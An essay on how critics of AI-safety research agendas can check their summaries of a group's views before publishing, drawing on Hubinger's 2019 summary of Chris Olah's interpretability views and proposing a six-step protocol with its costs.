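Alignment researchers have at least one good example of a checked summary. In 2019 Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI and had many ideas about safety that nobody had written down. Hubinger (2019) set them out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, and warned at the top that everything in the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

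The summary lists four ways interpretability might help, in Olah's order of importance. Researchers could inspect a model for problems before releasing it, design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. They might also build "microscope AI", a model that people study to learn about the world but don't allow to act. Hubinger also recorded Olah's doubts, including that microscope AI probably couldn't compete with AI that acts on its own.

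Olah called the summary "pretty accurate" in the comments and then refined it. He credited much of the novelty to a wider circle of researchers and said Nick Cammarata had coined "microscope AI". He asked readers not to treat him as a spokesman for that circle, because some of its members disagreed with him about safety. His comment showed that a critic would be wrong to treat the post as the whole circle's position.

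Olah's answers to other readers were more useful still. According to the summary, he expected the benefits of interpretability to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. In the comments he explained that deliberate design was still far behind automated trial and error, so interpretability would benefit safety first. He added that he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be accelerating AI. That is close to a failure condition, and he stated it only because someone had pressed him. He also accepted that the approach might stop working for language models or very large models. But he complained that people had once thought vision models impossible to understand, and that they risked moving the goalposts by turning to harder kinds of model once researchers had made progress on those.

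A year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post and could go straight to its arguments because Olah had confirmed that it described his views. Filan argued that the post offered too little evidence that anyone could understand powerful systems. He also proposed Go as a test of microscope AI. Programs had been playing Go better than any human for years, and people had learned a lot from watching their moves, but as far as he knew nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside them. By contrast, Russell and Yudkowsky corrected Alexander's account of assistance games only after it was published.

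Another reviewer valued the content but found the genre to be "weird intellectual ghostwriting" and couldn't think of a way to avoid that. The discomfort is reasonable. Hubinger was sympathetic to Olah and wanted more people to be able to think like him. A hostile critic might have got less of Olah's time.

### A short protocol

A critic of a group's plan to monitor models' written reasoning, for example, can get most of the benefit with much less effort than Hubinger spent.

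1. Name the version, with its date and authors: "the plan that the group posted on March 4, 2026".
2. Quote each claim that the critique will attack, and say where it appeared. If the leader made a bolder claim in a talk, quote that separately.
3. Summarize the theory of impact in a page or less, without objections, and mark any step that is a guess.
4. Send the quotations and the summary to a named member of the group. Ask which statements the group doesn't hold and what it would put in their place, and allow two weeks for an answer.
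5. Publish the outcome with the critique, whether the group approved the summary, corrected it, refused or didn't reply. If it refused, print its reason.
6. Put any steelman in a separate section, and say who invented it.

The critic doesn't have to send proponents the objections, because proponents know best what they meant but have no special authority on whether the criticism succeeds.

### What it costs

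Asking proponents for approval gives them power over the critique, because they can refuse every draft or promise comments that never arrive. A fixed deadline limits the harm. If a group revises its plan about once a year, there is only about a 4% chance that the plan will change during a two-week wait.

A group can also use its approval to retreat to a weaker claim. Its leader might approve the sentence "we expect to catch some careless attempts" while still telling funders that the monitor will keep advanced AI safe. The critic should then print the approved sentence beside the dated quotation of what the leader told funders, and ask which one the funding depends on. For the same reason, proponents shouldn't be able to remove an accurate quotation by refusing to approve it, and may only add that they no longer believe it.

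Some writers have better access to researchers than others. Hubinger could talk to Olah at length, while a student in another country may get no reply. Readers shouldn't hold a group's silence against the student or treat it as an admission by the group, which may receive dozens of such requests. If an agenda has no leader, there may be nobody to ask. Critics who will need a group's cooperation again may also soften what they write.

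Approval also goes out of date. The 2023 critique of interpretability linked to Hubinger's summary nearly four years after Olah had approved it, and by then Olah had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. The date of an approved summary matters as much as the date of the plan, and a critic who relies on an old summary should ask for approval again.

The more a critic asks for, the more effort they should also put into stating the other side's view. A comment on one experiment needs only a correct quotation, and anyone can discuss a published theorem without permission if they include its assumptions. A critic who wants funders to close a whole line of research can reasonably be expected to spend two weeks finding out whether its proponents recognize the description.
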